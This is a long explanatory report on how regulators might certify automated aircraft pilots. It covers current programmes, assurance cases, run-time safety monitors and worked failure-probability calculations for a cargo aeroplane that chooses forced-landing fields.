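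Speech is an easier problem than judging fields in some ways. Controllers use standard phrases, and conventional code can check whether a requested height is above the terrain. Pilots also repeat instructions aloud so that controllers can correct mistakes. Suppose the system mishears one instruction in 1,000, and controllers miss one wrong reply in 50. One misheard instruction in 50,000 would then get through:

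0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002

This protection works only if the reply and the command come from the same interpretation of the controller's instruction. A crew can repeat the right heading but set the wrong one on the autopilot, and the controller will hear nothing wrong. Merlin's software could prevent this by using one stored value for both, and testers could check that it does.

Later in August, Merlin received a New Zealand design organisation certificate, which lets its qualified engineers approve certain design changes. The certificate applies to the company, not to an individual aircraft programme (Ryan, 2026, *Merlin Gains New Zealand Design Authority*). The authority will agree the scope of the delegated work separately for each project.

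### The federal trials

In 2026 the United States began the eVTOL Integration Pilot Program, which lets companies fly useful missions before their aircraft have type certificates. eVTOLs are electric aircraft that take off vertically, but the programme also includes conventional aeroplanes. State and local governments work with manufacturers and operators. The government chose eight projects in March, and these covered 28 states by December, according to AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026).

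The first flights were in July, when Beta Technologies' electric aeroplanes carried a genetically modified pig heart from Virginia to Baltimore in ordinary piloted operations. In late August, the helicopter operator Bristow made the programme's first flights with nobody aboard, using Elroy Air's cargo aircraft in Louisiana. Reliable's October flight was also part of the programme, and the company plans cargo flights from Albuquerque to Santa Fe and to Durango, Colorado.

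The FAA wants operational data to inform future certification standards and rules for fitting these aircraft into ordinary airspace. Public accounts give no more detail. Daleo (2026), in *DOT's 26-State Electric and Autonomous Aircraft Trials Officially Begin*, reports that the trials should last at least three years. For a software pilot, the most useful data would be a record of every human intervention and the reason for it.

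Joby Aviation flew an automated Caravan across the country in September. The aircraft covered 3,199 miles eastbound, and the safety pilot aboard made no control inputs, as Ryan (2026) reports in *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast*. An operator on the ground monitored the flights.

At roughly 180 miles per hour, that distance takes about 18 hours. By the 3/n rule, 18 hours without an intervention shows only that a pilot would need to intervene less than about once every six hours. The journey was an impressive demonstration over varied country, but justifying the removal of the safety pilot would take far more flying.

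### Passengers without a pilot aboard

Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, is developing a four-seat air taxi with no pilot aboard. A supervisor on the ground could oversee up to three aircraft at once. In 2022 Wisk described its decision-making software as rule-based and deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same result. The current model first flew in December 2025, after more than 1,600 test flights of earlier models. AIN reported on 1 December 2026 that the FAA had not issued a type certificate for any electric vertical takeoff and landing aircraft (eVTOL), the category that includes Wisk's.

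Sharing a supervisor creates something else to prove. Suppose each aircraft needs the supervisor's full attention for five minutes in every hour, at random times. When one needs help, the chance that at least one of the other two needs it at the same moment is:

1 − (11/12)² ≈ 16%

A thunderstorm could make all three aircraft need help at once, so the true figure might be higher. Wisk must either show that the supervisor can handle that or make each aircraft safe without immediate help.

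EHang already has a type certificate for a pilotless passenger aircraft. China's aviation authority certified the two-seat EH216-S in October 2023, after writing special conditions for it and reviewing laboratory, ground and flight tests. Passengers have no flying controls, and staff at a ground centre monitor the aircraft. In March 2025 the authority approved two companies to operate it commercially, initially for sightseeing.

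That Chinese certificate approves more than a demonstration of pilotless passenger flight. But the aircraft flies short, planned routes between prepared sites, which avoids many of the decisions that an airline or cargo pilot makes. The certificate also doesn't oblige foreign authorities such as the FAA or EASA to approve the aircraft. They would need to examine the evidence against their own requirements.

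### Could an airliner manage with one pilot?

EASA has studied a smaller change, in which one airline pilot flies during cruise while the other rests outside the cockpit. European rules require two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet. Airbus and Dassault approached EASA between 2019 and 2022 about relaxing the rule, according to Travel Tomorrow. A group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre then investigated whether the change could be as safe as keeping both pilots on duty.

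The researchers reviewed earlier work, interviewed manufacturers, ran a large survey and carried out two simulator experiments. One took place in an A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes how nine crews each faced a sick passenger on one flight and the failure of two hydraulic systems on another. The resting pilot returned two or three minutes after a call for help but could not take part until 15 minutes after the call, to allow for the confusion people often feel after waking.

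All nine pilots flying alone completed the hydraulic checklist correctly, but three rated their mental workload above 8 out of 10. One accidentally disconnected the autopilot and noticed only because this set off another warning. In the medical scenario, a pilot chose an airport that had closed and discovered the mistake while explaining the plan to the returning colleague. The 15-minute rule was also unrealistic, as six of the nine returning pilots in the hydraulic scenario started helping early.

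The experiment was good at finding hazards, but it can't show how common they are. Only nine crews took part, and the resting pilots knew they would soon be called back and didn't sleep. No comparison group flew the same scenarios with both pilots in their seats throughout, so the results don't show how many of the mistakes a second pilot would have prevented.

Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that researchers could not currently demonstrate equivalent safety. A colleague can notice when a pilot becomes ill and ask questions, but existing sensors are less reliable, especially for subtle problems. A pilot woken in an emergency may think poorly for up to 35 minutes. Rutten, Zon and Roelen also found no technology that could replace all the checks pilots make on each other's work.

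Manufacturers had not supplied details of some proposed cockpit systems, so the researchers couldn't estimate how much those systems would help. The conclusion therefore means only that reduced crews have not been shown to be safe. EASA has responded by concentrating on new cockpit technology for flights with two pilots. Any later reduction in crew would depend on data from those flights.

IFALPA welcomed the finding but called it "not a final verdict", according to Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. The European Cockpit Association argues that putting economic gains first tends to harm safety. Airbus has said that new technology could help pilots organise their time better, and that it was studying single-pilot operation only during cruise. An industry source quoted in Aviación al Día's *European regulator rules out single pilot flying by 2030* (2023)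 said an A350 flown this way would have extra automatic protection against fire and engine failure.

Both sides have a financial interest. The unions are right that the evidence is missing, but the study doesn't support the stronger claim that technology could never replace the second pilot. Some of the obstacles it identifies, such as confusion after waking and the need for toilet breaks, would disappear without a human crew. The lack of a cross-check would remain, because a software pilot can also choose a closed airport and may have no colleague to whom it must explain the plan.

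### Programmes and anchors

| Programme | Systems, software and hardware evidence | Human in charge | Flight experience | Learned parts | Granted by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garmin Autoland | Accepted for particular aircraft | Pilot aboard, until an emergency | Test flights; first real emergency landing in 2025 | None known | FAA certification since 2020 |
| Reliable Robotics | Plan and methods accepted; evidence incomplete | Pilot aboard at first, later on the ground | Demonstrations, mostly with a safety pilot | None aboard, according to the company | No certificate for the system |
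| Merlin | Third software review complete for two components | Pilot aboard at first | Test flights | Speech understanding | Design organisation certificate, but none for the system |
| Joby's Caravan | No approval announced | Safety pilot aboard and operator on the ground | Coast-to-coast demonstration | Unclear | No certificate for the system |
| Wisk | Certification under way | Supervisor on the ground | Over 1,600 flights of earlier models | None in decision-making, by its 2022 description | No FAA type certificate |
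| EHang EH216-S | Accepted under Chinese special conditions | Staff at a ground centre | Test flights and approved operations | Unclear | Chinese type certificate and operating approvals |

Most of these applicants rely on conventional code for flying and keep a person in charge, aboard or on the ground. Merlin has disclosed a learned component in a limited role, where fixed rules and a controller may catch some of its errors. Developers can also use machine learning on the ground to help design fixed code, as the drone company Zipline described to NBAA.

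This is a sensible way to get a first approval, because the authority can use methods it already trusts, but it limits how useful these programmes are as precedents. Autoland chooses an airport when no pilot can, and EHang carries passengers without a pilot aboard, but both need prepared landing places. None of the six programmes has announced an application to let a neural network choose an unprepared field to land in when no human can intervene.

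## How could the anchors be combined into one case for a software pilot?

A company seeking approval for a software pilot to choose an unprepared field to land in would need nearly every anchor, because none of them covers the whole decision. It might submit a model checker's results, a fault tree for the flight computer, 14,400 simulated engine failures and an examiner's report. Someone would then have to explain why this evidence together shows that the aeroplane is safe, in enough detail for an authority to challenge the reasoning.

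### Claim, argument and evidence

An assurance case is a written explanation that makes a claim about the system, presents evidence, and argues why the evidence supports the claim. Rushby thinks all certification has this structure, even when nobody has written the argument down.

One claim in the case might be that the cargo aeroplane's software pilot never steers towards a site beyond gliding range. The evidence might be a model checker's report that the software never steers towards a site it has calculated to be out of range. To support the claim with this report, the developer also has to show that the model matches the program, that the range calculation is right and that the aeroplane glides as well as the calculation assumes. Each of these is a smaller claim that needs its own evidence, such as a proof of the calculation or a set of test glides. The developer keeps dividing claims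 until each one depends on something an engineer can check.

Reviewers then look for "defeaters", which are reasons the claim could be false even though the evidence is sound. One defeater for this claim is ice on the wings.

Evidence from several methods is more convincing when the results agree. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) discusses this approach as "corroborative" verification. But methods can agree because they share a mistake. If the proof, the simulator and the examination all use a map that puts the edge of a quarry 200 metres from its true position, a glide into the quarry could pass all three. An assurance case therefore needs its own search for common causes of failure, in the evidence as well as in the aeroplane.

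### Standards or custom safety cases?

An assurance case about safety is usually called a safety case. Some industries expect each developer to write one, and the UL 4600 standard guides makers of fully automated vehicles in writing theirs. Aviation mostly expects developers to follow common standards such as DO-178C instead.

Rushby sees merit in both. Standards contain a lot of experience, and a system that follows them is very likely to be adequately safe. There is also a community that knows how to apply them. But standards change slowly and can obstruct new designs. A general standard may demand too much work on one part of a system and too little on another, and because the argument for safety is unwritten, nobody may notice the part that got too little.

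A custom safety case can fit the system exactly, leave out unnecessary work and allow new methods. But one developer's argument has had far less collective scrutiny, especially where the system is novel.

Rushby gives the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, as a warning. One caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. An independent review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod's safety case was worthless. It also found that the people preparing the case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had been flying for over 30 years. A company that has spent years and its investors' money on a software pilot would be at least as tempted to assume from the start that it was safe.

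A software pilot will need some custom argument, because the draft standard for learned components only goes up to level C and the landing decision is level A. It would be sensible to follow the standards wherever they fit and keep the custom part small enough for outsiders to challenge thoroughly. The authority should also pay some people to look for flaws in it.

### Three properties in place of a long list

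The FAA has sponsored an attempt to combine the two approaches. In December 2015 it brought together specialists from industry and government to reduce the many objectives for software, hardware and systems to a few general ones. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, a NASA document, explains the three that resulted:

- **Intent:** the written description of what the product should do is a correct and complete record of what people need from it, including what the regulations and the safety assessment demand.
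- **Correctness:** the product does what the description says in all foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** anything in the product that the description doesn't call for has no unacceptable effect on safety.

The cargo aeroplane could fail on any of these separately. The 60-second deadline for choosing a site was a failure of intent, because software could meet it and still leave the aeroplane with nowhere to land. The misplaced brackets in the forced-landing rule were a failure of correctness. A leftover test routine in a borrowed software library would be a failure of innocuity if it started in flight and delayed the choice of a site.

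Holloway acknowledges that nobody has conclusively shown that these three properties are sufficient, and the document is not official guidance. The working group first tried to write fixed criteria for deciding whether a product has the properties. Case studies in 2018 showed flaws in these criteria, so the group turned to explicit arguments. *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) is a guide to writing and judging such arguments.

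An applicant following a standard negotiates how to meet objectives that already exist. Daw and Holloway point out in *From Skepticism to Understanding* that an applicant using the Overarching Properties must also propose and justify the objectives. This suits new technology, but it gives the authority much more to judge, and a poor argument could be accepted, as the Nimrod's was.

Daw and Holloway list several trials on systems that contain neural networks. In one, a network monitored the health of a battery in the power supply for an aircraft's recorder. The researchers established innocuity but could not fully show intent or correctness, because the data may not have been representative. Showing innocuity was useful for a level D function, whose mistakes can do little harm, but it would hardly help with the landing decision, where the main danger is that the network does its intended job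 badly.

Intent would be difficult too. Under the Overarching Properties, an applicant may state without justification that the people it consulted know enough to say what they want. The helicopter trials described earlier give a reason to doubt that they do, because the safety pilot rejected landing spots that met every written requirement.

### Matching the evidence to the decision

Fisher and colleagues divide an autonomous system's behaviour into three layers. This division helps a developer choose an anchor for each part of a software pilot.

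| Layer | What it covers | Example on the cargo aeroplane | Anchors that suit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Continuous low-level control, as in an autopilot | Holding the best gliding speed in gusts | Systems, software and hardware certification; flight tests; some theorem proving |
| Rules | Explicit instructions, such as the rules of the air | Dropping a field once it is out of range | Software certification; model checking |
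| Principles | Priorities for situations the rules don't fit, as in airmanship | Entering closed airspace to avoid gliding into a town | Examination by experienced pilots; model checking if the priorities are explicit |

Model checking suits the rules layer because rules deal with distinct cases that a tool can work through. The reactions layer deals with speed and height, which change continuously, so a model checker needs either a coarse approximation or more specialised mathematics. Theorem provers have had some success with problems of this kind, for example in proving that a control system is stable.

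The evidence for a software pilot's principles depends on the program. If its priorities are explicitly ranked, engineers can verify that it always follows that order, but if it is a neural network that learned its priorities from examples, examiners can only put it in difficult situations and watch what it does.

The framework should stop a developer from using good evidence about one layer to support a claim about another. For example, thousands of hours of steady autopilot flying are almost no evidence of whether the software pilot would enter closed airspace at the right moment. But the framework is about decisions and has no obvious place for perception, such as recognising a fence in a picture. All three layers can depend on perception, so the case also needs learning assurance.

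### Putting a guard on the software pilot

Run-time assurance limits what a complex function, here the software pilot, can do, so the developer has to prove less about it. A simpler monitor checks the software pilot's inputs, outputs or both. The software pilot's commands reach the autopilot unless the monitor detects danger, in which case a switch disconnects the software pilot and a trusted backup takes over. *GURU* (2026) traces this design to the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001.

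The standards body ASTM covers the method in F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*. The current version (2021) presents run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for complex functions. The method can be used with commercial products not developed to aerospace standards. ASTM says the monitor, switch and backup must meet the assurance level the safety assessment gives them. The 2021 title covers aircraft in general. The title still mentioned only unmanned aircraft when Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include FAA and Boeing staff, described the revision in progress.

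For a level A function, these trusted parts would need to be level A, while the complex function could be level C. That would keep a neural network within the limit of the draft learning standard. According to Fenn and colleagues, current processes would allow this only if the network really reaches level C, the monitor correctly detects all of the network's failure conditions in all operating conditions, and no failure of the network can disable the monitor. Engineers could probably meet the last requirement by isolating the monitor, but Fenn and colleagues consider it unclear whether engineers could meet the first two for a learned component. A developer can also claim the reduction to level C only once, so this reduction can't be combined with one already made elsewhere in the design.

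Gliding range is a good thing for a monitor to check because the calculation is simple enough to prove correct. From 1,000 metres up, the cargo aeroplane can glide 10 kilometres in still air, so a monitor that requires a 10% margin would accept sites up to 9 kilometres away. If the software pilot picked one at 9.5 kilometres, the monitor would reject it and the backup would steer for the nearest reachable site on its stored list. The monitor needs to receive height and speed directly from trusted sensors, because if the software pilot processed the readings first, one mistake could affect both.

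### Ten thousand times a thousand

Engineers can't normally multiply the failure probabilities of two programs, as the earlier experiment with 27 versions showed, because the programs tend to fail on the same difficult cases. Suppose two programs each accept a bad site on one forced landing in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would accept one on a landing in a million. But suppose all the failures occur in the hardest 1% of landings, perhaps when the sun is low, and each program fails on a tenth of those. The chance that both fail is then:

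0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴

That is a hundred times worse than the independent figure.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, proved that multiplication is valid in a different case, when one of the two is simple enough that it may be perfect. A perfect monitor, in the sense introduced earlier, never misses a dangerous choice. A bad choice can therefore get through only if the software pilot makes one and the monitor is imperfect. The proof then assumes the worst, that an imperfect monitor misses every bad choice. Whether the monitor contains a flaw was settled before take-off, and it gives no information about whether the software pilot will choose badly on this particular landing. So:

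P(bad choice gets through) ≤ P(bad choice) × P(monitor imperfect)

If the software pilot chooses badly after one engine failure in 10,000, and there is one chance in 1,000 that the monitor is imperfect, the limit is:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

Littlewood and Rushby consider a probability of imperfection between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a simple, thoroughly verified channel, though they admit that nobody has experience assessing such a number.

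The result also assumes that nothing can defeat both parts at once, such as a shared sensor or a misunderstanding of what counts as safe. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a separate probability. They suggest 10⁻⁵, a cautious figure borrowed from British nuclear practice:

10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁷ ≈ 10⁻⁵

The shared causes now make up 99% of the risk, so improving the software pilot or the monitor would hardly change the total. Littlewood and Rushby developed this version for systems that respond to rare demands, such as shutting down a reactor, and a forced landing is also a rare demand. For a monitor that watches a continuously operating aircraft system, they use failures per hour, and they think careful design can make the shared part of the risk small.

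Both original figures are also uncertain. Littlewood and Rushby report a rule from another paper for combining them: "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an authority is 95% sure of the software pilot's figure and 90% sure of the monitor's, it can be at least 85% sure of the product. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand…*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, later extended the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel, which fails so rarely that it is as good as perfect in practice. It is easier to believe that real software is quasi-perfect than that it is perfect.

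An authority that doesn't accept probabilities for design errors wouldn't approve an aeroplane based on this calculation. But the calculation gives a reason for the existing practice of pairing a level C function with a level A monitor, which had previously depended mostly on engineering judgement.

### When the monitor can't see the fence

The range monitor has no information about fences, so it is certain to be imperfect for that hazard. The second factor is therefore 1, and the monitor gives no protection against it.

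A second neural network could look for fences, but it would be too complex to call possibly perfect. Fenn and colleagues note that many monitors for detecting unfamiliar inputs are also learned. The original network could output a confidence estimate with each answer, but *GURU* points out that such estimates become less reliable on data unlike the training data. The aeroplane would need them most on exactly that data. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses uncertainty only as a reason to stop relying on a component, not as a guarantee of safety.

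A separate sensor could check for conditions in which the network is known to perform badly. For example, a light meter could reject pictures taken at dusk, but it would not detect thin white fence tape at noon.

### When the backup has nowhere to go

Monitors work best when the aircraft can do something safe while the problem is sorted out. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) lists the usual responses under ASTM's standard as ending the flight or loitering. The cargo aeroplane can't loiter without an engine, and it still needs a way to end the flight safely.

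Its backup steers to a surveyed site on a stored list. Suppose that on 30% of the route there is no such site in range. If the software pilot chooses badly once in 10,000 engine failures and the monitor catches it, the backup still fails in 30% of those cases:

10⁻⁴ × 0.3 = 3 × 10⁻⁵

With 10⁻⁵ for shared causes, the total is about 4 × 10⁻⁵, which is within the limit of 10⁻⁴ worked out earlier for a bad choice after an engine failure.

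False alarms change this completely. If the monitor wrongly rejects one good choice in 100, and the backup has no site in 30% of those cases, the risk is:

0.01 × 0.3 = 3 × 10⁻³

This is 30 times the limit, and it comes entirely from the equipment meant to make the aeroplane safer. The monitor would have to keep false alarms below about one in 5,000.

A false alarm made a real emergency worse on American Airlines flight 903 in May 1997. The pilots of the Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main displays temporarily went blank. A monitor was designed to treat roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of a faulty data connection, so it triggered a reset when the aeroplane really did roll that fast. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor worked as specified, so a perfect version of it would have done the same.

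The cargo aeroplane's designers could reduce the danger by letting the monitor overrule the software pilot only when the backup has a stored site in range. A false alarm would then send the aeroplane to a surveyed site, which is usually harmless. If no stored site is in range, the software pilot would keep control, because landing in a doubtful field is probably better than having nowhere to land.

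But exceptions like this can disable a monitor when it is needed. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power from two engines because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. A separate unit could warn of low fuel, but the warning computer ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of them was still calculating correct commands, but these never reached the pumps. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers added the condition to prevent false alarms. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed between tanks, which would have given an earlier warning and probably few false ones. They generally recommend taking the monitor's rules from the safety case, because a monitor based on the software's own requirements will repeat any mistakes in them.

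### The case for the cargo aeroplane

The table brings together the evidence a developer could assemble for each duty of the missing pilot. The strengths are judgements that assume the developer has done all the work well.

| Duty of the pilot | Anchors that cover it | Strength | What nothing covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the aeroplane under control | Systems, software and hardware certification; flight tests | Strong | Damage that changes how it flies in a way nobody modelled |
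| Notice that the engine has stopped and start a forced landing | FMEA; software certification; formal methods | Strong | Early signs that no sensor measures, such as an odd vibration |
| Work out which sites are in reach | Proof of the calculation; test glides; run-time monitor | Strong | Sudden changes of wind near the ground |
| Follow the rules of the air | Model checking; software certification | Fairly strong | Parts of a rule that the formal version leaves out |
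| Break a rule when safety requires it | Examination; model checking of explicit priorities | Moderate | Conflicts that nobody thought to include |
| Cope with faulty instruments | Fault trees; STPA; independent sensors | Moderate | Patterns of false readings that nobody foresaw |
| Judge whether an unfamiliar site is clear | Learning assurance; checks of real fields; examination | Weak for level A | Obstacles that don't show up in the picture |
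| Choose between several poor sites | Examination on unseen landscapes | Weak | An agreed definition of a wrong choice |

### One field, from claim to gap

The duty of judging an unfamiliar landing site shows how the parts of a case affect one another. The developer's main claim is that the software pilot has less than a 10⁻⁴ chance of heading for an unsafe site after an engine failure. The developer divides this into claims that the site is in range, that the camera and position sensor are working, and that the network classifies the field correctly.

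Each of these uses some of the allowance. Suppose the developer reserves 10⁻⁵ for errors in range and 10⁻⁵ for faulty equipment. Testing the camera only every 100 hours would exceed the equipment limit, so the developer must now test it before every flight. The remaining 8 × 10⁻⁵ is for the network. With nine blocked fields in view, its probability of wrongly clearing each one can be at most about 8.9 × 10⁻⁶. To show this by the 3/n rule, the developer needs the network to judge about 340,000 blocked fields without a mistake, compared with 270,000 if the network had the whole allowance.

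Suppose the developer has all the anchors: records of where the pictures came from, visits to confirm what was in each field, tests on the aircraft's own computer and a good report from the examiners. The developer still has to show that these fields are like the ones the aeroplane will meet. Farmers also move electric fences from week to week, so a visit on Thursday may not confirm what was in a picture taken on Monday. An assessor can address this doubt by asking for each visit to take place on the day the picture is taken.

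A fence too thin to show up in the camera's pictures is a harder problem. The network could judge every picture as well as anyone could and still send the aeroplane into the fence. Fenn and colleagues describe a method that draws a larger box around each detected obstacle, with a mathematical guarantee that the box contains the whole object, but the guarantee doesn't cover obstacles the network has missed. The software pilot could look again from lower down, but if the fence becomes visible at a height of 150 metres, the aeroplane has only about 37 seconds and 1.5 kilometres of gliding left, which may not be enough to reach another field.

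A laser scanner would give a monitor its own view of the ground. The scanner would have to detect thin tape from far enough away, and the monitor might reject good fields because of tall grass, as the laser-equipped helicopter did with tumbleweeds. Nobody has shown that such a monitor could meet level A.

The developer could instead make a smaller claim if the operator flew only where a surveyed site was always in range. The camera would then only have to check for people, vehicles and new obstacles on a known piece of ground. The cargo aeroplane can glide 9 kilometres from its height of 1,200 metres in a headwind of 10 metres per second, so the sites could be no more than 18 kilometres apart, less some allowance for turning. A 500-kilometre route would need about 28 of them, and the operator would have to pay somebody to keep them clear.
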